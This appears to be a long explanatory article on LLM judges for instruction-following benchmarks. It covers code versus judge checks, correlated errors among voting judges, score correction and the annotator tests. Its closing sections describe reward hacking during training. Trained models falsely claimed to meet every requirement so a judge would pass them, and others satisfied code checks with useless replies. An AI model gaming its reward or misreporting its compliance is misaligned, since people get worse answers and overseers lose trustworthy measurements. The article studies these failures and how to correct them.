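| Requirement | What code can check | What is left for a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5–8 hikes in the Ozarks | The number of hikes | Whether the trails are in the Ozarks |
| Trail names in bold, italic and underlined headers | All of it | Nothing |
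| 1–3 brief paragraphs describing each hike | The number of paragraphs | Whether they are brief and describe the hike |
| Hikes in order of average time, shortest first | The order of the stated times | Whether the stated times are right |
| Times in the format "Xhrs Xmins" | All of it | Nothing |
| Two trails from the previous turn replaced | Whether the old names are gone | Whether an old trail appears under another name |

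In the published grading of one response, the only violation was that the headers were bold but not italic or underlined. A program would find this every time. It would also compare the stated times without error, whereas in RubricEval GPT-4o did worst on requirements about the order of items.

Writing these checks takes work, however. IFEval can reuse its programs because its types of requirement are fixed, but the hiking checklist needs a program that recognizes where each hike begins and ends, and an unexpected layout could cause an error. Code is most dependable when the instruction specifies the layout, as in a request for JSON with named fields.

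Moving the countable requirements to code also leaves the judge with the ones that are harder to define. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) checks some requirements with code functions and others with GPT-4o-mini, using a separate call for each. On 250 responses, the judge's agreement with expert annotators was 0.82, while the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.94. The scoring rule may explain part of this gap. GPT-4o-mini rated compliance from 1 to 10, and about half the maximum score was enough to pass, so a response could pass a requirement it had only partly met.

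## Can agreement among several judges replace human labels?

The human labels for IF-RewardBench's 842 instructions cost about $15,000. It would be cheaper to ask several LLM judges and accept the verdict they agree on. In a test on checklist requirements, four judges were right 96.6% of the time when they all agreed, but when they disagreed, a majority vote was right only 69.5% of the time. Even unanimous verdicts can't fully replace human labels, because judges often make the same mistake.

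### Four judges and 506 labelled items

Pan and colleagues tested this while deciding how to label RubricEval. They collected 253 items on which four LLM judges had disagreed, and two annotators labelled each item separately, then discussed any conflicts. The response met the requirement in 120 cases and violated it in 133. They also added a version of each response that GPT-4.1 had edited to reverse the correct verdict, which gave 506 items, half met and half violated.

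The researchers compared several ways of reaching a verdict with the human labels.

| Method | Items | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Four judges agree | Undisputed | 96.6% |
| Majority vote of the four | Disputed | 69.5% |
| Best single judge (o3) | Disputed | 79.9% |
| o3 and DeepSeek-R1 agree after reading the four judges' reasons | Disputed, without the items on which these two differed | 85.4% |

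The last method is the one that produced RubricEval's HARD labels.

On disputed items, asking one stronger judge, o3, worked better than counting the votes of four judges. The comparison puts the vote at a disadvantage, because a dispute means that at least one of the four voters is wrong, and o3 wasn't a voter. Some disputes may also have been two-to-two ties. If a third of them were, and a coin flip decided those, the three-to-one votes would have been right about 79% of the time. Still, a developer whose judges disagree faces this same situation, and asking a stronger judge is the better way to resolve the disagreement.

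The 96.6% figure is harder to apply elsewhere. Half of the items began as disputes and are probably harder than ordinary requirements, but the other half are edits that annotators had confirmed as clear. The researchers also chose the four judges partly for their accuracy on this same set, which makes the figure a little too favorable.

The 96.6% rate is also lower than one might expect from four good judges. If each judge were right 80% of the time and their mistakes were independent, their unanimous verdicts would be right 99.6% of the time. That figure would fall to about 96.6% if each judge were right only 70% of the time. Some of the shortfall may come from wrong human labels, and the rest would come from mistakes that all four judges share.

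### Why a vote needs independent errors

Suppose three judges are each correct on 70% of requirements and err independently. All three are correct on 34.3% of requirements (0.7³), and exactly two are correct on 44.1% (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is correct on 78.4%. If the three always err on the same requirements, the majority is correct on only 70%, the same as a single judge.

Other patterns are possible with the same three judges. The table shows four of them.

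| How the errors fall | Majority correct | Judges unanimous | Unanimous verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 78.4% | 37% | 92.7% |
| All three together | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| Always exactly two together | 55% | 55% | 100% |
| Never two together | 100% | 10% | 100% |

A developer without human labels sees only the "Judges unanimous" column. The judges that always make the same errors agree on every case, so they look the most reliable, but nearly a third of their unanimous verdicts are wrong.

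The idea that more voters give a better answer comes from the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, which requires voters to be independent and right more than half the time. Hard cases also make the accuracy condition harder to meet. Three independent judges that are each right 56% of the time, roughly GPT-4o's accuracy on RubricEval's HARD items, would reach only 59% by majority vote, and nine would reach 64%.

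### Do judges from different companies make different mistakes?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, and their majority answer was the reference label. The nine-judge vote was right 72.0% of the time, but it would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges' errors had been independent. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the best judge beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

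Kohli summarizes the loss as an *effective number of votes*, which is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) for *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*. Here *r* was 0.391, so nine judges give 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

This number measures lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. In the table above, judges that always err in pairs have an error correlation of 0.29 and count as 1.9 votes, while judges that always err together count as one. Yet the majority vote is correct 55% of the time when judges err in pairs, compared with 70% when they all err together.

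Newer and more accurate judges share more of their mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test set for judges. They chose the better response 92% of the time on average. When one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected from independent errors. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, little better than one judge alone. If their errors had been independent, it would have been right about 98% of the time.

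Wrong reference labels probably inflate this result. If 3% of the labels were wrong and all three judges were right about those pairs, the bad labels would account for more than a third of each judge's apparent errors, and all three judges would share those errors. But wrong labels can't easily explain why the frontier models' errors overlapped so little with those of smaller open models. The error correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and only 0.07 between a frontier model and a smaller open model.

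That low correlation is a reason to use mixed groups of judges, but the small models are also much less accurate. Adding five of them to six leading models doubled the effective number of votes on RewardBench, from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed group's vote was 91.5% accurate, slightly better than the six leading models' 90.0% but below the 93.3% from GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok alone.

Choosing judges from different companies doesn't reliably help either. In Kohli's test, the two judges with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But *SynthAVE* (2026), which covers product data for online shops, found that errors were more correlated within a model family (0.53) than across families (0.34).

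*SynthAVE* also shows that voting can help. Its 21 judge configurations counted as only 2.6 votes, yet the group beat every individual judge. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that a majority vote across models agreed with individual people more than the average model did, by 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha. Beating the average judge is easier than beating the best one, but a developer needs human labels to know which judge is best. Without them, voting is a reasonable way to avoid depending on a bad judge.

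The evidence for voting on instruction-following cases is discouraging. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026), five judges voted on LLMBar's pairs, and the majority chose the wrong response 37.1% of the time. In 2023, GPT-4 alone, with a plain prompt, was wrong on only 26.9% of the harder Adversarial pairs. The five judges may have been weak models, but voting is also poorly suited to LLMBar because its wrong responses often look better than the right ones, so judges that prefer polish will make the same mistakes.

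Strong judges make some of the same mistakes here too. Hossain and colleagues tested six leading models on 400 RewardBench pairs. On 14 of the pairs, at least five of the six models were wrong, and four of those 14 came from the category for precise instruction following.

### Agreement with one another and with people

Rao and Callison-Burch measured both kinds of agreement in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (September 2026, revised in October). They compared three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Seven of their nine sets of material use graded criteria, such as grammar on a scale from 1 to 5. The next table gives quadratic-weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large differences more than small ones. The last column compares each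 human rater with the average of the others.

| Material | Judges with one another | Judges with human labels | One rater with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner essays | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Dialogue turns | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistant replies | 0.66 | 0.31 | – |
| Long answers | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies about a topic | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
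| Replies in a persona | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven sets. Noisy labels would have the same effect, so this alone doesn't prove that the judges share mistakes. On four of the six sets with several raters, the judges matched the labels better than one rater matched the others.

The essays are a clearer case of shared error. People put 36.3% of their ratings in the top two levels, while Jev and the LLM judges each put at most 4.2% there. Voting can't correct this error because all the judges share it. The median rating of the three LLM judges was 12.8 points less accurate than the best of them, and such a median didn't significantly beat the best single judge on any of the nine sets.

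Rao and Callison-Burch then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets, 84 in total, and checked how the three LLM judges ruled on them. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. The expected share was 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave that same wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and label. This baseline already accounts for a judge that is generally too strict on grammar, for example.

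These cases are extreme by design, and many may not be errors. On the six sets with several raters, the raters had split on 62 of the 72 items. But the LLM judges also repeated Jev's errors on medical answers from HealthBench, where the criteria are yes-or-no and the physicians agreed unanimously on 11 of the 12 sampled items. They did so in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with 10 expected. With a second classifier, made by Perplexity, the repeat rate on graded criteria was 86.5%, compared with 47.9% expected.

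*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) found a similar gap on 100 items from mathematics tutoring. Three models agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.755 to 0.781 but with the human consensus at only 0.524 to 0.597. The two human raters had agreed at about 0.59 before they settled their differences, so the models weren't much worse than a person at matching people. But the models' higher agreement with one another doesn't measure their accuracy.

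### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

If judges disagree because a requirement is vague, a developer could use their disagreement to find the vague wording and fix it, without any human labels. Han and Kim tested this in October 2026 with five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They split each set of grading criteria into clauses and measured how often the judges disagreed on each clause. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the most disputed clauses, using the items the judges had disagreed on and the judges' reasons, but no human ratings.

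On SummEval, a collection of news summaries rated by experts, the rewriting raised Krippendorff's alpha among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646. Kendall's tau between the judges' average score and the experts' changed by −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021. That interval is consistent with a small improvement or a small decline, but not with a gain close to the 0.069 rise in agreement among the judges.

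A control shows that choosing the disputed clauses mattered. When Claude rewrote the same number of other clauses, alpha among the judges was 0.572, almost the same as with the original wording. Agreement with the experts was slightly higher in the control than after the targeted rewriting (0.516 against 0.494), though the difference could be due to chance. On medical answers and dialogue replies, the targeted rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement. The medical test was weak because the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of its items.

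Clarifying a requirement could lead judges to agree on the wrong reading of it. In RubricEval's example of a painfully shy 11-year-old, suppose judges split over whether four clear paragraphs can sound shy, and an editor adds that shy means hesitant wording. The judges can now apply the requirement in the same way, but their shared reading is wrong if the annotators thought a shy child would write very little. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and human labels or the annotators' own instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

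Confusing wording can also make judges agree on a wrong verdict, so looking for disagreement would miss the error. A response meets one HealthBench criterion only if it does *not* ask the user follow-up questions. In a trial, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed an invented response that consisted entirely of follow-up questions. Claude correctly explained that the response failed but still returned "met".

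Neither of these studies tested instruction following directly. They cover essays, summaries, dialogue and medical answers, where many criteria are matters of degree, such as coherence or how engaging a reply is. Judges may share fewer mistakes when checking a word limit or a required heading. But leading judges also shared more errors than chance would produce on the checklists in RuVerBench.

### Where human labels are still needed

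Disagreement among judges is a good guide to which items people should recheck. In Pan and colleagues' results, the majority verdict was wrong on 30.5% of disputed items and the unanimous verdict was wrong on 3.4% of the rest, so rechecking disputed items will find about nine times as many errors per item. Kohli's nine judges show a smaller, roughly fourfold difference, with errors on 36.9% of disputed questions and 9.1% of unanimous ones.

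Rechecking only the requirements on which judges disagree can miss many errors, because judges usually agree on most requirements. Suppose they agree on 900 of 1,000 requirements and split on 100, with the error rates from the 506-item set. Each group would contain about 30 errors. A team that had a person recheck every dispute would remove only about half of the errors, and couldn't use the judges' verdicts to find the rest.

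More elaborate warning signs help somewhat. Ba and colleagues rank verdicts by risk, using how uncertain the judges are, how far each judge departs from what the others predict, and how much their answers shift when the prompt or the order of the responses changes. On LLMBar, the error rate was 37.1% overall and 23.8% in the half of verdicts ranked safest, which was lower than with any of the simpler rankings they tried.

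Unanimous verdicts are most useful for deciding which cases people can skip checking, once someone has measured how often those verdicts are wrong on the same kind of material. To measure this, people need to check a random sample of unanimous verdicts without seeing the judges' answers. If they find 7 errors in 200, the true error rate is probably between 2% and 7%. Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small trusted set, about 100 examples in their experiments, to estimate how accurate each judge is and which mistakes the judges share.

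Unanimous judges can also help find mistakes in existing human labels. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found 134 questions in a multiple-choice test about images on which every model that gave a usable answer chose the same option, but the answer key had a different one. It treats these as candidates for human review and doesn't correct the key automatically. When two models both disagreed with the key, they chose the same option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% by chance, so a unanimous answer against the key could be a shared mistake or a bad label.

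## What do judge errors do to benchmark scores and training, and how can they be corrected?

A benchmark score depends on the judge as well as the model. When Pan and colleagues compared three judges on a small model's responses to CFBench instructions, GPT-4o gave a score of 80% and GPT-5.1 gave 55%. With one-by-one grading and reasoning, the judges' scores still differed by up to 12 points.

Twenty-five points is more than the difference between many competing models. For example, He and colleagues measured GPT-5 at 77.9% and the older GPT-4.1 at 62.9% on AdvancedIF, where o3-mini graded every model. If two papers test these models with different judges, the weaker model could easily score higher.

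The CFBench experiment has no human labels, so the stricter score isn't necessarily the right one.

### How judge errors change a score

A judge makes two kinds of error, and they move a score in opposite directions. Let *p* be the true share of requirements that a model meets, *s* the share of met requirements that the judge passes, and *c* the share of violations that it catches. The judge correctly passes *sp* of all requirements and wrongly passes (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*), so the score it reports is:

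*q* = *sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)

The next table applies this to a judge with *s* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.40, the rates of the lenient judge in the earlier 100-requirement example.

| True share met | Reported score |
|---|---|
| 60% | 81.0% |
| 80% | 88.0% |
| 90% | 91.5% |
| 99% | 94.7% |

The judge scores the weak models too high and the best one slightly too low. When a model meets 99% of its requirements, the judge has few violations to miss and many met requirements to fail by mistake. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two errors cancel when the share of requirements met is (1 − *c*) / (2 − *s* − *c*), which is 92.3% for this judge.

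The judge also shrinks the differences between models. The measured gap is the true gap times *s* + *c* − 1, which is twice the judge's balanced accuracy minus 1. Here that factor is 0.35, so a true gap of 10 points, from 80% to 90%, appears as 3.5 points. No gap would appear with a judge that guesses, because its factor is 0. Gemini 3 Pro would show a little over half of any true gap, given its estimated error rates on IF-RewardBench.

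A smaller gap is harder to tell from chance. If requirements are independent, about 100 per model are enough for the gap between true scores of 80% and 90% to exceed its margin of error. With the lenient judge, the same comparison takes nearly 600 per model.

Ordinary error rates can produce the 25-point gap on CFBench. Suppose the small model met 65% of its requirements. A judge that passes 95% of met requirements and catches 48% of violations would score it at about 80%, while one that passes 80% and catches 91% would score it at about 55%. Many other combinations fit the two scores, so nobody can recover the true share without human labels.

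### Correcting a score

If a developer knows *s* and *c*, solving the formula for *p* gives the true score:

*p* = (*q* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

For the lenient judge, a reported 88% becomes (0.88 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.28 / 0.35 = 80%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to LLM judges.

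*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a count of similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. GPT-5.4 compared 65,704 pairs of comments. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly labeled 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. A judge this accurate can still need a large correction when one answer is rare. If GPT-5.4 called 5% of pairs similar, the corrected figure would be about 2%, because more than half of the pairs it called similar would actually be dissimilar.

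Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' responses. They estimated GPT-4.1-mini's error rates from 10% of the human labels and corrected its scores on the rest. The correction reduced the average bias for all six models they studied, but the 95% intervals around the corrected win rates were 18 to 27 points wide on average.

Corrected scores have wide intervals because dividing by 0.35 nearly triples any error in the numerator. Errors in *c* have an especially large effect. If the lenient judge's true *c* is somewhere between 0.30 and 0.50, the corrected score for its reported 88% could be anywhere from 72% to 84%.

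### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the labelled sample and on the responses it scores. Reusing one set of rates for several models reduces the labelling needed, but it can make the worse model score higher. Suppose a judge passes 95% of met requirements for both models, but catches 40% of model A's violations and 60% of model B's, perhaps because A writes more smoothly. Suppose also that the developer has measured the rates only on A.

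| | True share met | Reported score | Corrected with A's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85.0% | 89.8% | 85.0% |
| Model B | 88.0% | 88.4% | 81.1% |

B is actually 3 points better than A, but A leads by just over 1 point in the raw scores and by nearly 4 points after the correction.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with an answer key. Mistral Large judged whether each answer was correct. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

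| Estimate | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, the raw scores ranked the wrong model higher, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. The judge was close to guessing on Gemma's answers (*s* + *c* − 1 was 0.09) and considerably better on Qwen's (0.38). Correcting with separate rates for each model removed most of the error but gave an interval from −63.5 to +52.8, which is too wide to be useful.

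In mathematics, the judge's quality didn't differ clearly between the two models, so using the same error rates for both seemed defensible. The correction still turned a near-tie into a significant lead for Qwen, so a check of the error rates may not be enough to justify sharing them. These questions involve facts and calculations, where a judge has to know the answer, so the errors could be smaller for instruction following, but the mechanism is the same.

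PPI++, the last method in the table, starts with the share of requirements that people marked as met in a labelled sample. It then adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rate on all the responses and its pass rate on that sample. Suppose people mark 82% of the sample as met, while the judge passes 89% of the sample and 88% of everything. According to the judge, the sample was slightly easier than average, so the estimate moves down. If the fraction is one half, it falls by half a point to 81.5%.

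The fraction depends on how good the judge is. With a poor judge it approaches zero, and the estimate stays close to the human result. PPI++ therefore avoids the huge errors of the other correction, but it needs human labels for every model. Its interval can also miss the true difference, as it did in biology, where the interval ran from 5.9 to 23.7 and the true difference was 4.8.

Error rates also vary with the type of requirement, as GPT-4o's results on tone and order in RubricEval showed. Rates measured on a test with many tone requirements won't apply to a test that is mostly about layout. Estimating the rates separately for each type would solve this, but each type would need its own sample.

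Borrowing rates from a test of hard cases is even worse. GPT-4o is right about 56% of the time on RubricEval's HARD items. If that rate applied to both kinds of case, a reported score of 80% would correct to (0.80 + 0.56 − 1) / 0.12, or 300%. The mistake is obvious here because a score can't exceed 100%, but rates from a moderately difficult test would give a wrong score that looks plausible.

### All-or-nothing scoring

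Some benchmarks, such as AdvancedIF, count a response as correct only if it meets every requirement, so one wrong verdict can change the result for the whole response. AdvancedIF averages 6 to 10 requirements per instruction, depending on the category.

Suppose an instruction has eight requirements and the lenient judge makes its errors independently. A response with one violation passes if the judge misses the violation (probability 0.60) and accepts the other seven requirements (0.95⁷, or about 0.70). Such a response therefore passes about 42% of the time (0.60 × 0.70). The next table repeats this calculation for other responses.

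| Violations among eight requirements | Chance that the judge passes the response |
|---|---|
| 0 | 66% |
| 1 | 42% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 17% |

The judge rejects a third of the perfect responses, although it marks only 5% of met requirements as unmet. It also accepts some flawed responses, and a benchmark score can hide both kinds of error because they partly offset each other.

The share of responses that pass depends on whether the judge's errors are independent. If its false alarms cluster in a few responses, more of the perfect responses will pass than if the errors were independent. If the judge tends to miss several violations at once in responses that look good at first, more responses with two or three violations will pass.

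The results on AdvancedIF suggest that o3-mini isn't this strict. GPT-5 passed 86.9% of the single-message instructions, which have 7.44 requirements on average. Even if all its responses were perfect, o3-mini must have passed about 98% of the met requirements to produce that score, assuming independent errors. With *s* = 0.98 instead of 0.95, the perfect response in the example passes 85% of the time. The response with one violation also passes more often, 52% of the time if the judge still misses 60% of violations.

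Long checklists make this kind of scoring harsher. The system-prompt instructions in AdvancedIF have 9.81 requirements on average, compared with 6.08 for the conversations. With *s* = 0.98, a perfect model would score about 82% on system prompts and 88% on conversations. Judge errors may therefore explain a few points of a model's lower score on system prompts. A model that makes mistakes at the same rate on both would also score lower on system prompts, because more requirements give it more chances to fail.

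### Checking a judge before using it

The most direct check is to have people label a random sample of the cases the judge actually grades, without seeing its verdicts, and to measure *s* and *c* separately. The sample should include disputed requirements.

Measuring *c* requires most of the labels because it can only be measured on violations. Estimating a share to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence requires up to 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.10² cases, or about 96. If responses violate 15% of requirements, people have to label about 640 requirements to find 96 violations. The same sample contains 544 met requirements, enough to measure an *s* of 0.95 to within two points. If responses violate only 5% of requirements, people have to label 1,920.

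These are minimum figures because several requirements often concern the same response, and a judge that misreads it may get them all wrong. Such requirements provide less information than separate cases would. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handles a similar problem by repeatedly resampling whole papers, rather than single pairs, to calculate its intervals. The equivalent for a checklist is to resample whole instructions.

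Lee, Zeng and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed by changing the mix of cases in the sample. For the lenient judge, their rule would make violations about a third of the sample, even if only a fifth of all requirements are violated. But nobody knows which requirements are violated before labelling them. A developer could create violations by editing good responses, although a judge may catch these more easily than natural ones.

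Their paper also gives a lower figure, about 200 labels for a corrected score with an interval less than 10 points wide, but it comes from an unusually easy case. The judge in the example passes 30% of all responses, which equals its rate of false passes, so the estimated true score is zero and the interval cannot extend below it. If the same judge passes 70% of responses, their formula gives an interval about 17 points wide with 200 labels split evenly between correct and incorrect responses.

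Correcting a judge's score can also give a less precise estimate than using the human labels alone. Suppose a model meets 80% of its requirements and people label 640 of them. The share they mark as met is accurate to within about 3 points. If the developer instead uses those labels to measure *s* and *c* for the lenient judge, and then corrects the judge's score on an unlimited number of responses, the margin is about 6.5 points, more than twice as wide.

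Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out when a corrected judge does better than people alone. If the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of case and the true score is 80%, it must be about 89% accurate. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tested was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, which is an easier test for judges.

PPI++ wastes less data by combining the human labels with the judge's verdicts. With the lenient judge, 100 human labels would be, at best, as informative as about 123 human labels alone. For a judge like Gemini 3 Pro on IF-RewardBench, the figure is roughly 150.

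The correction therefore saves the most work when a developer measures the error rates once and reuses them for many models, but this is also where Fiedler's comparison went wrong. A reasonable compromise is to label some responses from each model and check that the rates are similar before reusing them across models. Fiedler recommends publishing *s*, *c* and their intervals for each model, and stating whether the score is raw or corrected.

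A high correlation with human scores isn't a substitute for this, because a judge that gives every response 0.3 points less than people do would still correlate perfectly with them. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 judges that compared answers with a reference answer. Thirty-six had a correlation of at least 0.80 with people's average scores, but only 27 of those agreed with individual people about as closely as people agreed with one another.

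### The alternative annotator test

Measuring *s* and *c* requires a single correct label for each requirement. Where people disagree, a developer can instead ask whether the judge fits in with a group of people as well as one of its members does. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this question into a statistical test:

1. At least three people label the same random sample of items, usually 50 to 100, and the judge labels them too.
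2. The researchers set one person aside. On each item, they compare how many of the remaining people agree with the judge and how many agree with the person set aside.
3. They calculate the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as that person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge. A tie counts towards both.
4. They test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, which reflects the lower cost of the judge. The suggested allowance is 0.10 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.20 for experts.
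5. They repeat this for each person and adjust the results for the number of comparisons.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose that on 100 requirements the judge agrees with the other annotators more than Anna does on 8, less on 12 and equally on 80. The judge's share is 0.88 and Anna's is 0.92. With the expert allowance, the judge's share must exceed 0.72, and it clearly does. With the crowd-worker allowance, it must exceed 0.82. It is above that too, but 100 requirements are too few to be sure the difference isn't due to chance.

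Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. With plain prompts, at least one model passed on eight of the datasets. None passed on MT-Bench, where experts compared two conversations, or on SummEval, where they rated summaries. Results also differed within a dataset of skin lesion images, where every model passed for color but had difficulty with shape. None of the ten datasets consists of checklist requirements, so a developer who grades instruction following would have to run the test on their own data.

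When violations are rare, a judge can pass the basic test without catching any of them. Suppose Anna marks 12 of 100 requirements as violated, and both of the other people agree with her on 10 of those. A judge that always says "met" does worse than Anna on those 10, better on 2 and the same on 88. The judge therefore does at least as well as Anna on a 0.90 share of the requirements, and she does at least as well as the judge on 0.98. With the expert allowance, the judge easily wins this comparison, and if the other two people have similar records, it passes the test. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modification for imbalanced labels, which a test of checklist grading would need.

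*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor published in November, handles this case better. It repeatedly draws a group of at least three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha for the group changes. By default, the judge passes only if it raises disagreement by less than 10%, with 95% confidence. In the example with Anna, the judge that always outputs "met" would clearly fail, because it would lower alpha from about 0.81 for the people alone to about 0.37.

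The newer test also doesn't need the same people to label every item, which makes it practical for larger teams. In 201 combinations of a judge and a dataset, the judge passed 71 times (35.3%) with the default prompt and 95 times (47.3%) with the best of five prompting methods for each judge. The second figure is probably optimistic for anyone who must choose a prompt in advance. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items were often enough, and they advise against using the test when the human labelers' own alpha is below 0.2.

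Neither test measures the error in a benchmark score. A judge can pass because people disagree widely with each other, so a developer who wants to publish a score still needs *s* and *c*.

### Training on a judge's verdicts

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each instruction, and training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. If a judge supplies the reward, the judge's mistakes also affect what the model learns.

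Random judge errors mostly weaken the reward signal in training. The lenient judge passes 95% of responses that meet a requirement and 60% of those that violate it. Complying still raises the expected reward, but by 0.35 instead of the full 1.0, so the model needs more attempts to learn the same thing. The formula that corrects a benchmark score doesn't help in training because it estimates how many passes are wrong, but not which ones.

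Judge errors that the model being trained can cause are more harmful. Suppose a noncompliant response's chance of passing rises from 60% to 90% when it ends with a claim that it meets every requirement. Adding the claim brings almost as much reward as complying and is much easier. Training then reinforces the claim instead of compliance, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

One published example shows how responses fooled He and colleagues' untrained judge by claiming full compliance. The user asks for an invitation to a child's dragon-themed birthday party with only five exclamation points. The model trained with that judge writes an invitation, states that it has five exclamation points, and then rewrites it repeatedly until the text breaks off. The model trained with the improved judge writes one clean invitation, but it contains ten exclamation points, so this training had not taught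 the model to follow a rule that code could check.

The researchers also added two requirements to every checklist, that the response contain no odd additions such as long self-evaluations and that its last sentence be complete. In a second example, a teacher asks for jokes about numbers. Without the added requirements, the model follows each joke with a note on which instructions it satisfies, then starts revising the set. With them, it just writes five jokes. He and colleagues report that this fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they don't say how often hacking occurred with and without the change.

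Training raised the model's score on AdvancedIF from 51.4% to 58.1%. The reward and the final score came from different LLM judges, but the model could still have gained partly by learning what such judges accept. On IFEval, which checks responses with code, the score rose only from 89.9% to 90.0%. This is only weak evidence against a real improvement, because IFEval tests simpler requirements and the model's score was already close to its limit. Human labels for responses from before and after training would show whether the model really improved.

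How the verdicts were combined into a reward also affected the results. A reward of 1 for meeting every requirement and 0 otherwise produced the 58.1%, while rewarding the share of requirements met produced 53.6%. The paper reports 55.7% for a mixture of the two, but the mixture's three category scores average only 52.8%, so it may have scored lowest of the three.

He and colleagues suggest that the share-based reward might be noisier because the judge makes mistakes on individual requirements. Simple arithmetic doesn't support this. With the lenient judge and eight requirements, the average reward is higher for a perfect response than for one with a single violation, and the gap is about half the typical random variation for both kinds of reward. Their other suggestion, that the all-or-nothing reward matches how AdvancedIF scores responses, seems more likely.

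An ordinary weak judge may do only modest harm when no training is involved. In the best-of-8 test on IF-RewardBench, the share of requirements met was only six percentage points higher for the best judge's picks than for the worst judge's. Training is riskier because it repeats the selection thousands of times and the model can adapt to whatever the judge misses.

### When code supplies the reward

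Accurate verdicts don't prevent reward hacking if the checklist leaves something out. The clearest measurements come from *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, published in October 2026. It mainly concerns rewards computed by code, which doesn't overlook violations as a lenient judge does. In one example, a prompt adds the requirement that the response include exactly five numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro's whole reply was "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which the program accepted. Judges rated the quality of that reply at 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the requirement.

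The researchers trained three small models on 95,373 prompts, each with one to five requirements checked by code. They trained two of the models both with and without reasoning, and tested the five resulting models on IFBench. GPT-5.6 Sol rated quality, meaning how well a response answers the underlying request, from 1 to 10.

| Average of five models | Requirements satisfied | Quality |
|---|---|---|
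| Before training | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| Reward from code alone | 44.93% | 2.96 |
| Reward with the correction (CALIF) | 34.64% | 4.59 |

Models trained with code checks alone met more requirements but gave worse answers. Quality fell by an average of 2.05 points on prompts where a model failed the check before training and passed it afterwards. The models improved most on requirements about specific words, but on those same requirements quality fell most and responses became much shorter.

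The correction, CALIF, uses the original model to estimate whether a response still looks like an answer to the request. Before training, that model writes one response to the full prompt and another to the request without the added requirements. CALIF then calculates the per-token probability of each response as a reply to the request alone. These two values set the lower and upper limits on that probability for responses the model writes during training.

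| Probability of the new response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below the lower limit | The score from code |
| Between the limits | The score from code, plus 0.1 if that score is above zero |
| Above the upper limit | Zero |

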